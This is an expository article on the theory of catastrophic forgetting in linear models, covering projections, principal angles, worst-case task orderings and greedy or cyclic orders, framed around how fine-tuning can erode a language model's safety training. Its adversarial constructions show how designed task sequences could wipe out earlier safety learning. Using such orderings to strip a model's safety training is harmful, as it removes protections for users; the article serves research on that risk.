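# Worst-case task orderings and task dissimilarity in theories of catastrophic forgetting, and what they imply for attacks on safety training

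## How forgetting is defined and measured in linear models

Catastrophic forgetting happens when training a model on something new makes it lose skills it had already learned. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 in the small neural networks of the time. Researchers in continual learning, the field that studies forgetting, train one model on a sequence of tasks and measure how well it still performs the earlier ones.

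Language models routinely go through such a sequence. A developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, and later the developer or a customer fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples), for instance on arithmetic or programming. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats the safety data as task 1 and the customer's data as task 2. Forgetting then shows up as a rise in the loss on the safety data, which measures how far the model's responses are from the intended ones.

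The order of two tasks can greatly affect how much a model forgets. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on nine pairs of tasks in both orders. When the model learned BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, and then grade-school science questions, its accuracy on BBQ fell by 43 points. In the opposite order, its science accuracy fell by 1 point. This was the largest difference between orders among the nine pairs, and the smallest was less than a point. Training on harmless data can also make a model less safe. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two models on three ordinary tasks in all six orders, and both models then complied with more harmful test requests than before.

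Experiments like these measure forgetting only for the tasks that were tried. They can't show how bad forgetting could get over every possible second task, because nobody can calculate in advance where a language model's training will end up. In linear regression, that calculation takes a line or two of algebra. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) argue in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* that theory has to begin with the simplest model in which forgetting occurs. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* that forgetting in this model already interacts with task similarity and the number of parameters. Some results carry over to very wide neural networks in the kernel regime, where a network changes so little in training that it behaves like a linear model.

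### Tasks and joint solutions

A linear model has d parameters, collected in a vector w, and its output for an input x is the weighted sum of the entries of x with the entries of w as weights. A task is a set of inputs with the outputs the model should give, trained on as one stage. For task m, stack the inputs as the rows of a matrix X_m and the correct outputs in a vector y_m. The loss on the task is the sum of the squared errors,

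L_m(w) = ‖X_m w − y_m‖²,

and it is zero only when every output is right.

The theory concerns overparameterized models, which have more parameters than the task has training examples, so many settings of w fit the data exactly. With three parameters, the settings that fit one example form a plane, and those that fit two examples (neither a multiple of the other) form a line. Evron and colleagues use a slightly more general condition, that the rank of X_m is less than d, so a task may have many examples as long as their inputs do not span all d dimensions.

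Tasks are jointly solvable, or "jointly realizable", when a single w fits all of them perfectly, meaning their solution sets share at least one point. The 2022 paper gives the example of a pedestrian detector that engineers train in one country after another. The streets look different in each country, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same, so one detector could be right everywhere. The only difficulty is that training covers the countries one at a time.

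The assumption excludes conflicting tasks, which no single setting of the parameters can fit at once. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) excludes them because a new task may directly contradict an old one, and forgetting the old one is then beneficial.

Jointly solvable tasks usually have many joint solutions. In the theory, w* denotes the one with the smallest norm (the shortest vector). It is the natural target because training starts from w = 0 and moves only in directions spanned by the tasks' inputs, so if repeated training on the tasks converges to a joint solution, it converges to w*.

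### Why training is a projection

Suppose we run gradient descent on one task from some starting point until the loss reaches zero. Infinitely many points have zero loss, so we need to determine which one gradient descent reaches.

The gradient of the squared loss is 2Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the task's inputs, so every training step moves w along some combination of those inputs. Moving from one solution to another leaves every output on the task unchanged, so that movement is perpendicular to every input. The set of points that training can reach from its start is therefore perpendicular to the solution set, and the two sets meet at exactly one point. By Pythagoras, every other solution is further from the start.

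Gradient descent run to convergence therefore stops at the point nearest its start that fits the current task. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives this argument, which also holds when each step uses only a random handful of the examples, and for any step size at which training converges. The same paper gives examples in which relatives of gradient descent stop at other solutions. The argument does not cover AdamW, the optimizer Ung and colleagues used, which is common for language models and rescales each parameter's step separately.

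In symbols, training on the task at step t gives

w_t = w_(t−1) + X_t⁺ (y_t − X_t w_(t−1)).

Here X_t⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X_t, the matrix that turns a set of output errors into the smallest parameter change that corrects them. Because w* also fits this task, y_t equals X_t w*. Putting that in and subtracting w* from both sides leaves

w_t − w* = P_t (w_(t−1) − w*), with P_t = I − X_t⁺ X_t.

The matrix P_t is an orthogonal projection that removes the part of the gap between the current parameters and w* that lies in the span of task t's inputs. If training starts from zero, the gap after k tasks is P_k ⋯ P_1 (−w*). The correct outputs affect this gap only through w*. For a fixed w*, the gap therefore depends only on which input directions each task uses and the order of the tasks.

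When each task has a single example, this is the procedure Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937 for solving systems of linear equations one equation at a time. Tasks with more examples correspond to a "block" version that Tommy Elfving described in 1980, which solves several equations at each step. Continual learning theorists still borrow heavily from the work on both. For example, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) treats forgetting on jointly solvable tasks as one application of a general result on gradient descent.

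A linear model with two parameters is enough to show forgetting. If we plot the first parameter on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, the solutions to a task with one example form a line. Here, w* is at the point (1, 0) and the model starts at the origin.

Suppose task 1 has the input (0.6, 0.8) and the correct output 0.6. Its solution line slopes downward and passes through w*. Training moves the model from the origin to the nearest point on this line, (0.36, 0.48). Suppose task 2 has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 1. Its solution line is the vertical line through w*, so training moves the model horizontally to (1, 0.48).

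The model now gets task 2 exactly right. On task 1, which it had also gotten exactly right before this stage, it outputs 0.984 instead of 0.6, a squared error of about 0.147. Its distance to w* fell from 1 to 0.8 to 0.48 over the two stages, so the second stage moved the model closer to a point that solves both tasks while making it worse at task 1. The size of the error on task 1 depends on the angle at which the two lines cross. With more parameters, a pair of tasks can have several such angles, called the principal angles between their input directions.

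### Forgetting and its worst case

Evron and colleagues define forgetting after k stages of training as the average loss of the final parameters on the tasks seen so far:

F(k) = (1/k) · [L_1(w_k) + L_2(w_k) + … + L_k(w_k)],

where L_t is the loss on the task trained at stage t. One might have expected the increase in loss since the model learned each task. The two are the same here, because training drove each task's loss to zero when the model met it. Some later papers rescale the quantity. The 2025 paper by Evron and colleagues puts a factor of one half in front, so its figures need doubling before anyone compares them with the 2022 ones.

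The average includes the task just learned, on which the loss is zero, so with two tasks, forgetting is half the loss on the first. In the graph-paper example, the squared error was 0.147, so forgetting was 0.074. This averaging limits the measure's usefulness for safety training. If safety is one task among a hundred, a loss of 1 on it adds only 0.01 to the average, so forgetting can be low even if the model has lost its safety training.

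Experimenters usually measure forgetting as a drop in accuracy rather than as squared error. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) follows the standard practice of subtracting the model's final accuracy on each earlier task from its best accuracy at any previous checkpoint, then averaging over the earlier tasks. Ung and colleagues use two tasks and subtract the accuracy on task 1 after both stages of training from the accuracy after the first. Unlike squared error, both measures can be negative when later training improves performance on an earlier task, as happened in a few of Ung and colleagues' pairs. The linear theory also computes its loss on the training examples themselves, whereas safety evaluations normally use requests the model has not seen. Tsipory and colleagues defend this choice as a way to study forgetting separately from generalization.

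Losses need a common scale to be comparable, since doubling all the outputs would quadruple every squared error. Evron and colleagues (2022) set this scale by requiring that every data matrix X_m have norm at most 1, so that it never lengthens a vector, and that w* have length at most 1. The first condition means that the loss on any task is at most the squared distance from the model to w*. The model starts with all its parameters at zero, so this distance starts at the length of w*, and projections never increase it. The loss on every task, and therefore the forgetting, stays between 0 and 1. The untrained model also has a loss of at most 1 on each task, so forgetting close to 1 means that the model does about as badly on its past tasks as if it had learned nothing.

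Worst-case forgetting is the largest value F(k) can take, for a given ordering, over all sets of tasks that are jointly solvable and obey the scaling. It is the most forgetting an opponent could cause by designing the tasks with knowledge of the training order, while obeying the scaling and leaving at least one w that solves them all. An upper bound on this quantity is a strong guarantee within those limits because it holds whatever the data are.

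In the 2022 paper, forgetting is catastrophic for an ordering if the worst-case forgetting does not shrink to zero as the number of training stages, k, goes to infinity. The term therefore describes an ordering rather than, as in everyday usage, a particular model that has lost a particular skill. An ordering can count as non-catastrophic even if forgetting remains substantial for a long time. Safety training followed by a single fine-tuning run has only two stages, so the relevant quantity is the worst-case forgetting at k = 2.

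### Distance to the joint solution, and regret

Distance to w*, which much of the older mathematics on repeated projections tracks, is one of two other quantities that look like forgetting but can behave very differently. Its square is an upper limit on forgetting, so a model that reaches w* forgets nothing, but a model can also forget very little while staying far from w*. For example, if two solution lines cross at an angle of 1 degree and a model sits on one of them at distance 1 from the crossing, it is less than 0.02 from the other line. With inputs of length 1, its squared error on the other line's task is about 0.0003. If training alternates between the two tasks, the model moves toward the crossing, but a small enough angle makes this arbitrarily slow. Evron and colleagues could prove bounds that hold for every set of tasks because they tracked the errors on the tasks rather than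 the distance to w*.

The other measure is regret, which is standard in online learning, where a model must make predictions as the data arrive. Average regret is the loss on each new task just before the model trains on it, averaged over the tasks. In the graph-paper example it is about 0.385, roughly five times the forgetting. For a safety-trained model, regret at the second stage is how poorly the model handles the customer's task before fine-tuning, while forgetting concerns how it handles harmful requests afterwards.

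Forgetting can be high while regret is low, or the reverse. If every task uses input directions orthogonal to all the others, the model forgets nothing, but its error on each new task is large before it trains on that task, so regret is large. The 2022 paper also gives a long sequence of tasks in which each task is so similar to the one before that the model is nearly right before it trains on it. In that sequence, regret tends to zero while forgetting tends to 1.

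## Task similarity when one model can satisfy every task

In the graph-paper example, the inputs of the two tasks were about 53 degrees apart, and training on task 2 raised the squared error on task 1 from zero to 0.147. The error would have stayed at zero if the angle had been 0 or 90 degrees. Evron and colleagues worked out exactly how worst-case forgetting depends on such angles for any two jointly solvable tasks.

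### Principal angles

Two tasks with one example each have a single angle between them. When the tasks have more examples, their inputs span planes or larger spaces, and it takes several angles, called principal angles, to describe how two such spaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one span and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions perpendicular to those that gave the earlier angles, until the smaller span has none left.

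Take a model with three parameters. The inputs of task 1 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which span a horizontal plane. The inputs of task 2 are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.87, 0.5), which span a plane tilted 30 degrees from the first. Both planes contain the direction (1, 0, 0), so the first principal angle is 0. The remaining directions, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.87, 0.5), are 30 degrees apart, so the second principal angle is 30 degrees.

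The angles depend on the spans, not on the individual inputs. If task 2 had the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0) instead, neither would be parallel to an input of task 1. But the two tasks' inputs would still span the same plane, so both principal angles would be 0.

### When training on task 2 does no damage

After both stages, the gap between the model and w* is P_2 P_1 (−w*), so the errors on task 1 are the entries of X_1 P_2 P_1 w*, up to sign. Evron and colleagues prove that the model forgets nothing, whatever the correct outputs are, exactly when every principal angle between the tasks is either 0 or 90 degrees. (The outputs must still leave the tasks jointly solvable.)

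The proof has two steps. The first is to show that "no forgetting for any outputs" means the same as X_1 P_2 P_1 = 0. If the matrix is zero, the errors are obviously zero. For the converse, note that any vector in the combined span of the two tasks' inputs is the shortest joint solution for some choice of outputs, namely the outputs it produces itself. If the model never forgets, the matrix must send all these vectors to zero. It also sends to zero any vector perpendicular to all the inputs, because P_1 and P_2 leave such a vector unchanged and X_1 then gives zero. Every vector is a sum of these two sorts, so the whole matrix is zero. (The published proof describes P_1 at this point as a projection onto the span of task 1's inputs, when it projects onto the directions perpendicular to them. The theorem is still correct.)

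Principal angles split the problem into separate planes, each containing one direction u from task 1 and one direction v from task 2, at an angle θ. After the model learns task 1, its gap to w* in a given plane has some length g and no component along u. Training on task 2 removes the component along v, which leaves a gap of length g cos θ perpendicular to v. The component of this remaining gap along u is g cos θ sin θ, which is the new error on task 1. It is zero for every g only if u and v are parallel or perpendicular.

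At 0 degrees, the tasks share a direction and require the same outputs along it, so the model has already learned from task 1 what task 2 requires there. At 90 degrees, training on task 2 moves the parameters perpendicular to task 1's inputs, so the outputs on task 1 don't change. A pair of tasks can have angles of both kinds. Their inputs can also look quite different, as long as one task's inputs lie entirely within the span of the other's. The theorem applies only when the tasks' required outputs are compatible, so it doesn't cover two tasks with identical inputs and opposite outputs, even though their angles are also 0.

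At angles in between, some outputs cause forgetting and others don't. If we reverse the order in the graph-paper example, the model first learns the task with input (1, 0) and reaches w* exactly. It then has nothing left to learn, so it forgets nothing, although the angle is still 53 degrees. Even this tiny model can forget much more in one order than in the other, as Ung and colleagues found with Llama 2. The principal angles are the same in both orders, and they only limit how much forgetting the outputs can cause.

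### The two-dimensional case

Suppose task 1 has the input (1, 0) and the correct output 1. Task 2 has the input (cos θ, sin θ), which has length 1 and is at an angle θ to task 1's input. If the joint solution is w* = (1, b), the correct output on task 2 is cos θ + b sin θ.

Training on task 1 moves the model from the origin to (1, 0). There its output on task 2 is cos θ, which is off by b sin θ. The smallest correction is a step of that length along task 2's input, which takes the parameters to (1 + b sin θ cos θ, b sin² θ). The output on task 1 is now 1 + b sin θ cos θ instead of 1, so the squared error is

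b² sin² θ cos² θ = (b²/4) sin²(2θ).

The sine gives the size of the step the model takes, and the cosine gives the share of that step along task 1's input. The model takes a small step when the tasks are nearly aligned, because it is already almost right about task 2. When they are nearly perpendicular, it takes a large step that barely changes its output on task 1. With b = 1, the error is about 0.03 at both 10 and 80 degrees, 0.19 at 30 and 60 degrees, and 0.25 at its peak, 45 degrees.

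The scaling in the 2022 paper requires w* to have length at most 1, and (1, b) is longer than that unless b is zero. Dividing both correct outputs by the length of w* meets this requirement and changes the error to b²/(1 + b²) · sin² θ cos² θ. At 45 degrees, this error approaches 1/4 as b grows, and it equals 1/4 when w* = (0, 1), which makes the correct output on task 1 zero. Under this scaling, a single later task can therefore raise the loss on task 1 to at most 1/4, so forgetting averaged over the two tasks is at most 1/8.

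This ceiling holds for any number of parameters and examples. With several principal angles, the gap to w* still has a total length of at most 1, so forgetting is greatest when the outputs place the whole gap in the plane with the most harmful angle. But the ceiling covers only one later task, and a long enough sequence of tasks can push forgetting close to 1.

The ceiling of 1/4 is relative to the length of w*, not to the outputs of task 1, so it doesn't guarantee that the model keeps at least three-quarters of what it learned. For example, with b = 3, θ = 45 degrees and no rescaling, the model outputs 2.5 on task 1 after learning task 2, when the correct output is 1. Its squared error is 2.25, while the untrained model, which output 0, had a squared error of 1. Learning task 2 has left the model worse at task 1 than it was before any training, even though one setting of the parameters solves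 both tasks and the forgetting is within the bound.

### Repeating the two tasks

If training alternates between the two tasks, every stage after the first shrinks the gap in each plane by a factor of cos θ. After k stages, with k even, Evron and colleagues find that

F(k) ≤ ½ · max over θ of (cos² θ)^(k−1) · sin² θ,

where θ runs over the nonzero principal angles. The bound is tight, meaning that for any set of angles some pair of tasks reaches it.

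The worst angle θ maximizes (1 − s)^(k−1) · s, where s = sin² θ. The maximum is at s = 1/k, which gives 45 degrees for k = 2, as before, but about 13 degrees for k = 20. The worst angle shrinks toward zero as training goes on. The table gives the largest possible forgetting for tasks with a single angle between them.

| Angle | After 1 cycle (k = 2) | After 10 cycles (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.0038 | 0.0033 |
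| 13° | 0.024 | 0.0094 |
| 45° | 0.125 | 0.0000005 |
| 80° | 0.015 | practically 0 |

At 45 degrees the model forgets a lot at first, but each stage halves the squared gap, so it soon gets both tasks right. At 5 degrees it forgets little at first and then barely improves. Even at the worst angle for each k, forgetting falls roughly as 0.18/k, so alternating between two jointly solvable tasks is never catastrophic in the sense of the 2022 paper. For a single fine-tuning run, the relevant column is k = 2, where intermediate angles cause the most forgetting.

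### Does overlap make forgetting worse?

A year earlier, Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) had concluded in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix* that forgetting gets worse as two tasks align. They studied neural networks in the kernel regime, where the network is linear in a fixed set of features of each input. They measured forgetting as the squared change in the network's outputs on task 1. For jointly solvable tasks that the model fits exactly, this equals the loss on task 1.

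Their formula for forgetting uses the same quantities as the two-dimensional example. One is the overlap matrix, O = V_1ᵀ V_2, where the columns of V_1 and V_2 are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the features of task 1 and task 2, respectively. Its singular values (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along its main directions) are the cosines of the principal angles. Another is the residual, the model's errors on task 2 just before training on it. The residual determines the step the model takes, and the overlap matrix determines how much of that step affects task 1.

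With two tasks and no weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), Evron and colleagues agree with this formula. They object to the upper bound that Doan and colleagues derive from it, which is

forgetting ≤ σ² · cos² θ_min · (length of the step on task 2)².

Here σ measures how strongly task 1's data vary along their main direction, and θ_min is the smallest principal angle. The bound replaces the overlap matrix with its largest cosine, as if the entire step went in the direction the two tasks share most. For jointly solvable tasks, the model has the least to correct in that direction.

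The counterexample in the 2022 paper has four parameters. Task 1 has one example, with input (1, 0, 0, 0) and correct output 1/√2. Task 2 has that example and a second one, with input (0, 1, 0, 0) and the same output. Training on task 2 can't make the model forget task 1, since task 2 contains it, so the true forgetting is 0. But the smallest principal angle between the tasks is 0, so its cosine is 1, and the step on task 2 has length 1/√2. Squaring that length and halving the result to average over the two tasks gives a bound of 1/4. The bound is too high because it multiplies the overlap in the first coordinate by a step that lies wholly in the second.

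When there is only one angle, the bound is exact. In the two-dimensional example, the step has length b sin θ and the bound gives b² sin² θ cos² θ, which peaks at 45 degrees. One can conclude that alignment is dangerous only by holding the step fixed as the cosine grows, but for jointly solvable tasks the step shrinks as the tasks align. Doan and colleagues themselves note that a model with no residual has nothing to learn and so forgets nothing. Their warning makes more sense for conflicting tasks, where the residual can stay large however closely the inputs align. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, found that similar input features combined with dissimilar outputs were catastrophic in a linear model.

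Doan and colleagues tested their bound on 15 tasks made from images of handwritten digits, rotated differently for each task. Accuracy on task 1 dropped less when the largest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix between tasks 1 and 15 was lower. This supports methods that reduce overlap by blocking updates along the directions an old task uses, which Doan and colleagues also study. But the pair of tasks was the same throughout, so the result doesn't compare similar pairs with dissimilar ones.

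### What happens in neural networks

Researchers had already observed in experiments that forgetting can peak at intermediate similarity. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) began with two results on image classifiers that seemed to contradict each other. In the first, a network that had learned to tell two kinds of object apart forgot less when it next learned another pair of objects than when it learned a pair of animals, so similarity seemed to help. In the second, a network learned two animals and two objects together. When it then learned another pair of objects, it forgot more about the original objects than about the animals.

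Ramasesh and colleagues argue that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. The network trained only on objects hadn't learned to represent animals differently, so it represented both follow-up tasks much like the first, and the slightly less similar one did more damage. The four-class network had learned to separate animals from objects, so training on new objects had little effect on its animal classes. They supported this explanation with a model in which features are frozen after task 1 and only the last layer keeps learning. In that model, the change in any output on task 1 is at most the feature overlap times the size of the loss gradient on task 2, times the learning rate. Forgetting therefore requires overlap, but overlap doesn't always cause forgetting, since training further on identical data does no harm.

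They then varied similarity by blending the images and labels of task 1 with those of a dissimilar task in different proportions. Forgetting was worst for the intermediate blends. Low forgetting is expected when the blend contains none of the new task, because the second task is then just task 1 again. It is more surprising that forgetting also fell when the second task was most different.

Later theorists found the same peak in small networks whose training they could calculate. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) distinguishes the similarity of the features two tasks need from the similarity of how the tasks use them. *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) proposes a mechanism for the peak. When the tasks are similar, gradient descent tends to reuse hidden units that task 1 has already shaped, and when they are very different, it recruits idle ones. At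 intermediate similarity, it still reuses the task 1 units, but changes them so much that they no longer work well for task 1.

It's less clear when the peak should appear. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, attribute it to networks whose hidden units have specialized, each representing one feature of the task. In unspecialized networks, they find that forgetting changes in only one direction as similarity increases. Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, report nearly the reverse, with a peak before the units specialize and forgetting that falls as similarity increases afterwards. Part of the disagreement may come from measurement, since Marchetta and colleagues compare specialized networks at equal progress on task 2. Their networks are large enough to represent both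 tasks and have a separate output layer for each, so a conflict between the tasks does not explain the forgetting.

The same paper covers LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning language models that freezes the original weights and trains a small added matrix. LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but not how much those directions overlap with the ones task 1 needs. In the unspecialized networks, forgetting under LoRA still peaked at intermediate similarity. Freezing the hidden units that mattered most for task 1 removed most of the peak.

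Adding a layer can cause forgetting that the two-task theorem rules out. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 305 people and one small network per person to place plants on a ring. In task A, each plant's winter position was a fixed rotation from its summer position. Task B used new plants and either the same rotation as task A or one that differed by 30 or 180 degrees. Each plant had its own input, so the principal angles between the two tasks' inputs were all 90 degrees, and a one-layer linear model would have forgotten nothing.

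The networks had two layers whose weights multiply each other, which made them nonlinear in their parameters though still linear in their inputs. They applied the new rule to the old plants after the 30-degree change, but went back to the old rule without difficulty after the 180-degree change. Holton and colleagues traced this to the hidden layer, which represented the similar rules in shared directions and the opposite rules in separate ones. People showed the same pattern more weakly, and those who avoided interference resembled networks in the kernel regime, which kept the two tasks separate.

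Other work finds no peak. In *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026), a network learned task 1, then four other tasks, then a target task. It forgot more of task 1 when the target shared fewer classes with task 1. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, fitted a formula in which forgetting under LoRA rises steadily with the smallest principal angle between the tasks' gradients, so forgetting is greatest when the gradients are perpendicular. The fit was nearly perfect on synthetic tasks. On real images, the simple correlation between angle and forgetting was negative (−0.51), and it became positive only when Steele analyzed the layers separately. Steele attributes the reversal to differences in task difficulty and describes the formula as an empirical regularity, not a strict derivation. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*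 (2026) reports no statistically significant effect of similarity alone on forgetting.

These studies measure similarity in different ways, by shared classes, by the angle between gradients, or by the rule that generates the outputs. Two tasks can be similar on one measure and dissimilar on another, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Forgetting also depends on the amount of feature learning. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) describes a sharp jump from low to high forgetting as networks change their features more, at a point that depends on how similar the tasks are.

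The most direct evidence for language models comes from *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), which covers four models, from GPT-2 Small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Fine-tuning on one task hurt the other more when the two tasks shared a larger number of important components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning improved performance on the other task for every model and pair of tasks, by 2% to 84%. Freezing any part of a model leaves less of it free to change, which could explain some of the improvement.

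## How the order and number of tasks change the worst case

If one model can satisfy both tasks, training on a single later task can raise the loss on task 1 to at most 1/4. Each further task raises this limit. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that when a model trains once on each of k jointly solvable tasks designed by an opponent, worst-case forgetting approaches 1 as k grows, with a gap of at most a constant times 1/√k. Much of the later theory is about which task orderings rule out such cases.

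### Near-total forgetting in a single pass

The proof needs only two parameters. Each task has one example with an input of length 1, so its solutions form a line, and all the lines cross at w*. Suppose the model is on task 1's line, at distance 1 from w*. Training on the next task moves the model to the nearest point on that task's line. If the angle between the two lines is δ, this point is at distance cos δ from w*.

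If the next line is perpendicular to the first, the model lands exactly on w* and solves everything. An opponent does more damage by making the same 90-degree turn gradually. Split it into n equal steps, with one task per step, and every stage multiplies the distance by cos(90°/n). The last line is perpendicular to the first, so the whole remaining distance counts as error on task 1, and the loss there is

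cos^(2n)(90°/n).

This is 0.25 for 2 steps, 0.78 for 10 and 0.976 for 100. The progress toward w* in each step shrinks with the square of the angle, so with ten times as many steps, each makes about a hundredth as much progress and all of them together make about a tenth as much. Evron and colleagues compare this to the quantum Zeno effect, in which many closely spaced measurements steer the state of a quantum system.

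The opponent can leave out the last task and still cause the same error on task 1. One step before the end, the model is slightly further from w*, but a slightly smaller share of that distance counts as error on task 1, and the two effects cancel. For n = 2, this leaves a single later task at 45 degrees, and the error again reaches the ceiling of 1/4.

After task 1, the gap between the model's weights and w*, the solution shared by all the tasks, is perpendicular to task 1's inputs, so it causes no error on task 1. Later tasks can turn the gap toward those inputs, and the part that lies along them becomes error. The full turn is 90 degrees, and the gap shrinks least when it turns in equal steps. For a given number of later tasks, no other jointly solvable sequence can therefore do more damage to task 1, in any number of dimensions. Nine later tasks can raise the loss on task 1 to 0.78, and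 99 can raise it to 0.976. In the linear theory, a long series of fine-tuning runs can thus do far more damage to safety training than a single run can.

The average loss is still moderate. With 101 evenly spaced lines, the loss falls from 0.976 on the first task to 0 on the last, and averages 0.49. Evron and colleagues raise the average by placing most of the tasks near the first one, almost at right angles to the last. To push forgetting above 1 − ε, they use 72/ε² + 1 tasks. For ε = 0.1 that is about 7,200 tasks, of which about 7,080 lie within 7.4 degrees of the first line and the other 120 cover the remaining 82.6 degrees.

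The proof multiplies three factors and shows that each is at least 1 − ε/3. The first is the share of the squared distance that remains after the huddle, and the second is the share that remains after the sweep to the last line. The third is the proportion of tasks in the huddle, reduced slightly because those tasks aren't exactly perpendicular to the last one. The 7,200 tasks in this example are more than are needed for forgetting of 0.9, since they produce about 0.97. About 420 tasks nearly identical to the first, followed by 50 spread evenly over the turn, are enough for 0.9.

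Regret stays low in this sequence, but the model ends up much worse than if it had never been trained. Before training, its average loss over all 7,200 tasks is only about 0.015, so it is nearly right about most of them. Parameters of zero must also already solve task 1, or the gap would not have its full length after that task.

Forgetting depends on the order of the tasks as well as the tasks themselves. If the model trained on the same tasks in reverse, it would begin with the task whose line is perpendicular to the gap, reach w* in one stage and forget nothing.

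### Greedy orderings

Small steps keep the model far from w*, so one countermeasure is to make each step as large as possible. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance to w* falls in each stage by the square of the distance the model moves. Tsipory and colleagues study two such greedy orderings. The maximum-distance rule picks the task whose solutions are furthest from the current parameters, and the maximum-residual rule picks the task with the greatest loss. Either rule would defeat the construction above, because it would pick the perpendicular line first.

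They compared both rules with random order in two experiments. The first used 50 regression tasks of rank 10 in 100 dimensions, with random Gaussian inputs. The second used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, divided at random into 50 two-way classification tasks. For these, they trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed image network, with a penalty for moving far from the previous parameters. Both greedy rules gave a lower average loss than random order on the regression tasks and a higher average accuracy on the photographs. The maximum-residual rule did just as well when they estimated each task's loss from 1% of the data (five photographs per class).

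These results fit earlier experiments on small neural networks. Bell and Lawrence, in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning* (2022), defined a distance between every pair of tasks and compared different orders for learning the whole collection. They expected a model to do best when similar tasks followed each other. According to Tsipory and colleagues, they often found that it did better when dissimilar tasks followed each other, although the differences weren't always statistically significant. Li and Hiratani later reached the same conclusion with stronger statistical evidence, and also recommended leaving the most typical tasks until last. A typical task resembles many of the others, so a model that has just learned it does fairly well on them.

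Training on similar tasks in succession keeps regret low, so people who need good predictions during training may prefer it. But Tsipory and colleagues find that in most studies, the final loss over all tasks is lower when consecutive tasks are dissimilar.

They also prove two guarantees for tasks of rank d − 1, which determine the parameters in every direction but one. The near-total forgetting construction uses such tasks. After a single maximum-distance pass through T of them, the average loss is at most 1/(eT), or 0.0037 for 100 tasks. Measured relative to the length of w*, the final distance to w* is at most the square root of the distance under the best possible order, so if the best order ends at 0.01, the maximum-distance order ends at 0.1 or closer.

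With tasks of other ranks, a single greedy pass can fail. For any d of at least 30, Tsipory and colleagues construct d − 1 jointly solvable tasks on which both greedy rules end with an average loss of at least

1/8 − 1/(4d).

This is 0.117 for 29 tasks in 30 dimensions and almost 0.125 for 999 tasks in 1,000 dimensions. In the larger example, the average loss rises slowly during training. A single greedy pass is therefore catastrophic in the sense of the 2022 paper, though 1/8 is far below total forgetting. The construction needs more dimensions as the number of tasks grows. In three dimensions, they found collections of up to 40 million tasks whose final loss stays above a fixed level of only about 0.00003.

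A short calculation shows why it matters that tasks can't repeat. The squared step lengths add up to at most 1, so among k steps, at least one has a squared length of at most 1/k. If tasks can repeat, the maximum-distance rule selects the furthest of all the tasks at each step, so just before that short step the loss on every task was at most 1/k. In a single pass, the rule selects only from unused tasks, so a short step doesn't limit the loss on earlier ones.

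Even with repetition, this result applies to only one model at some point in training, and the average loss can rise again afterwards. For the final model, Tsipory and colleagues prove that the loss under the maximum-distance rule with repetition falls at least as fast as a constant times k^(−1/3). In their experiments on random data, repetition helped the greedy ordering and slightly hurt the random one, but their classification experiments didn't always show this.

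They also propose a hybrid that starts greedily and switches to random order once the steps become short. Any guarantee for random order without repetition carries over to the hybrid. In practice, it performed better than random order but worse than the purely greedy order, so getting the guarantee sacrifices some typical performance.

### Repeating the tasks in a fixed cycle

With two alternating tasks, worst-case forgetting falls roughly as 0.18/k. For a cycle of three or more tasks, the bounds also depend on the number of tasks, T. Evron and colleagues proved in 2022 that after at least T full cycles, with k stages in all, worst-case forgetting lies between T²/(24ek) and the smaller of

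T²/√k and T²(d − r)/(2k),

where r is the largest rank of any task. Forgetting under a cyclic ordering therefore always shrinks to zero eventually.

The proof of the upper bounds relates forgetting at the end of a cycle to how much the squared distance to w* falls over the next cycle. When a cycle ends, the loss on task 1 is at most the squared distance the model will move in the next stage, when it trains on task 1 again. The squared distance moved equals the fall in squared distance to w* during that stage, so it can't exceed the fall over the whole next cycle. The model reaches task m only after m − 1 other stages, and allowing for its movement during them multiplies the limit by m. Averaged over the tasks, forgetting is at most about T/2 times the fall over the next cycle.

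All these falls add up to at most 1, so their average over n cycles is at most 1/n. But the fall in one particular cycle can be larger than the average, because a model may move little for many cycles and then move a lot. Evron and colleagues get around this in two ways. One is to add up the falls for a full set of perpendicular starting gaps. This total never increases from one cycle to the next, so its value in cycle n is no greater than its average, but the resulting bound includes the factor d − r. The other is to measure how much one more cycle changes the combined projection. This quantity also never increases and doesn't depend on the dimension, but they can bound only its square by T/n, which is why the result contains √k.

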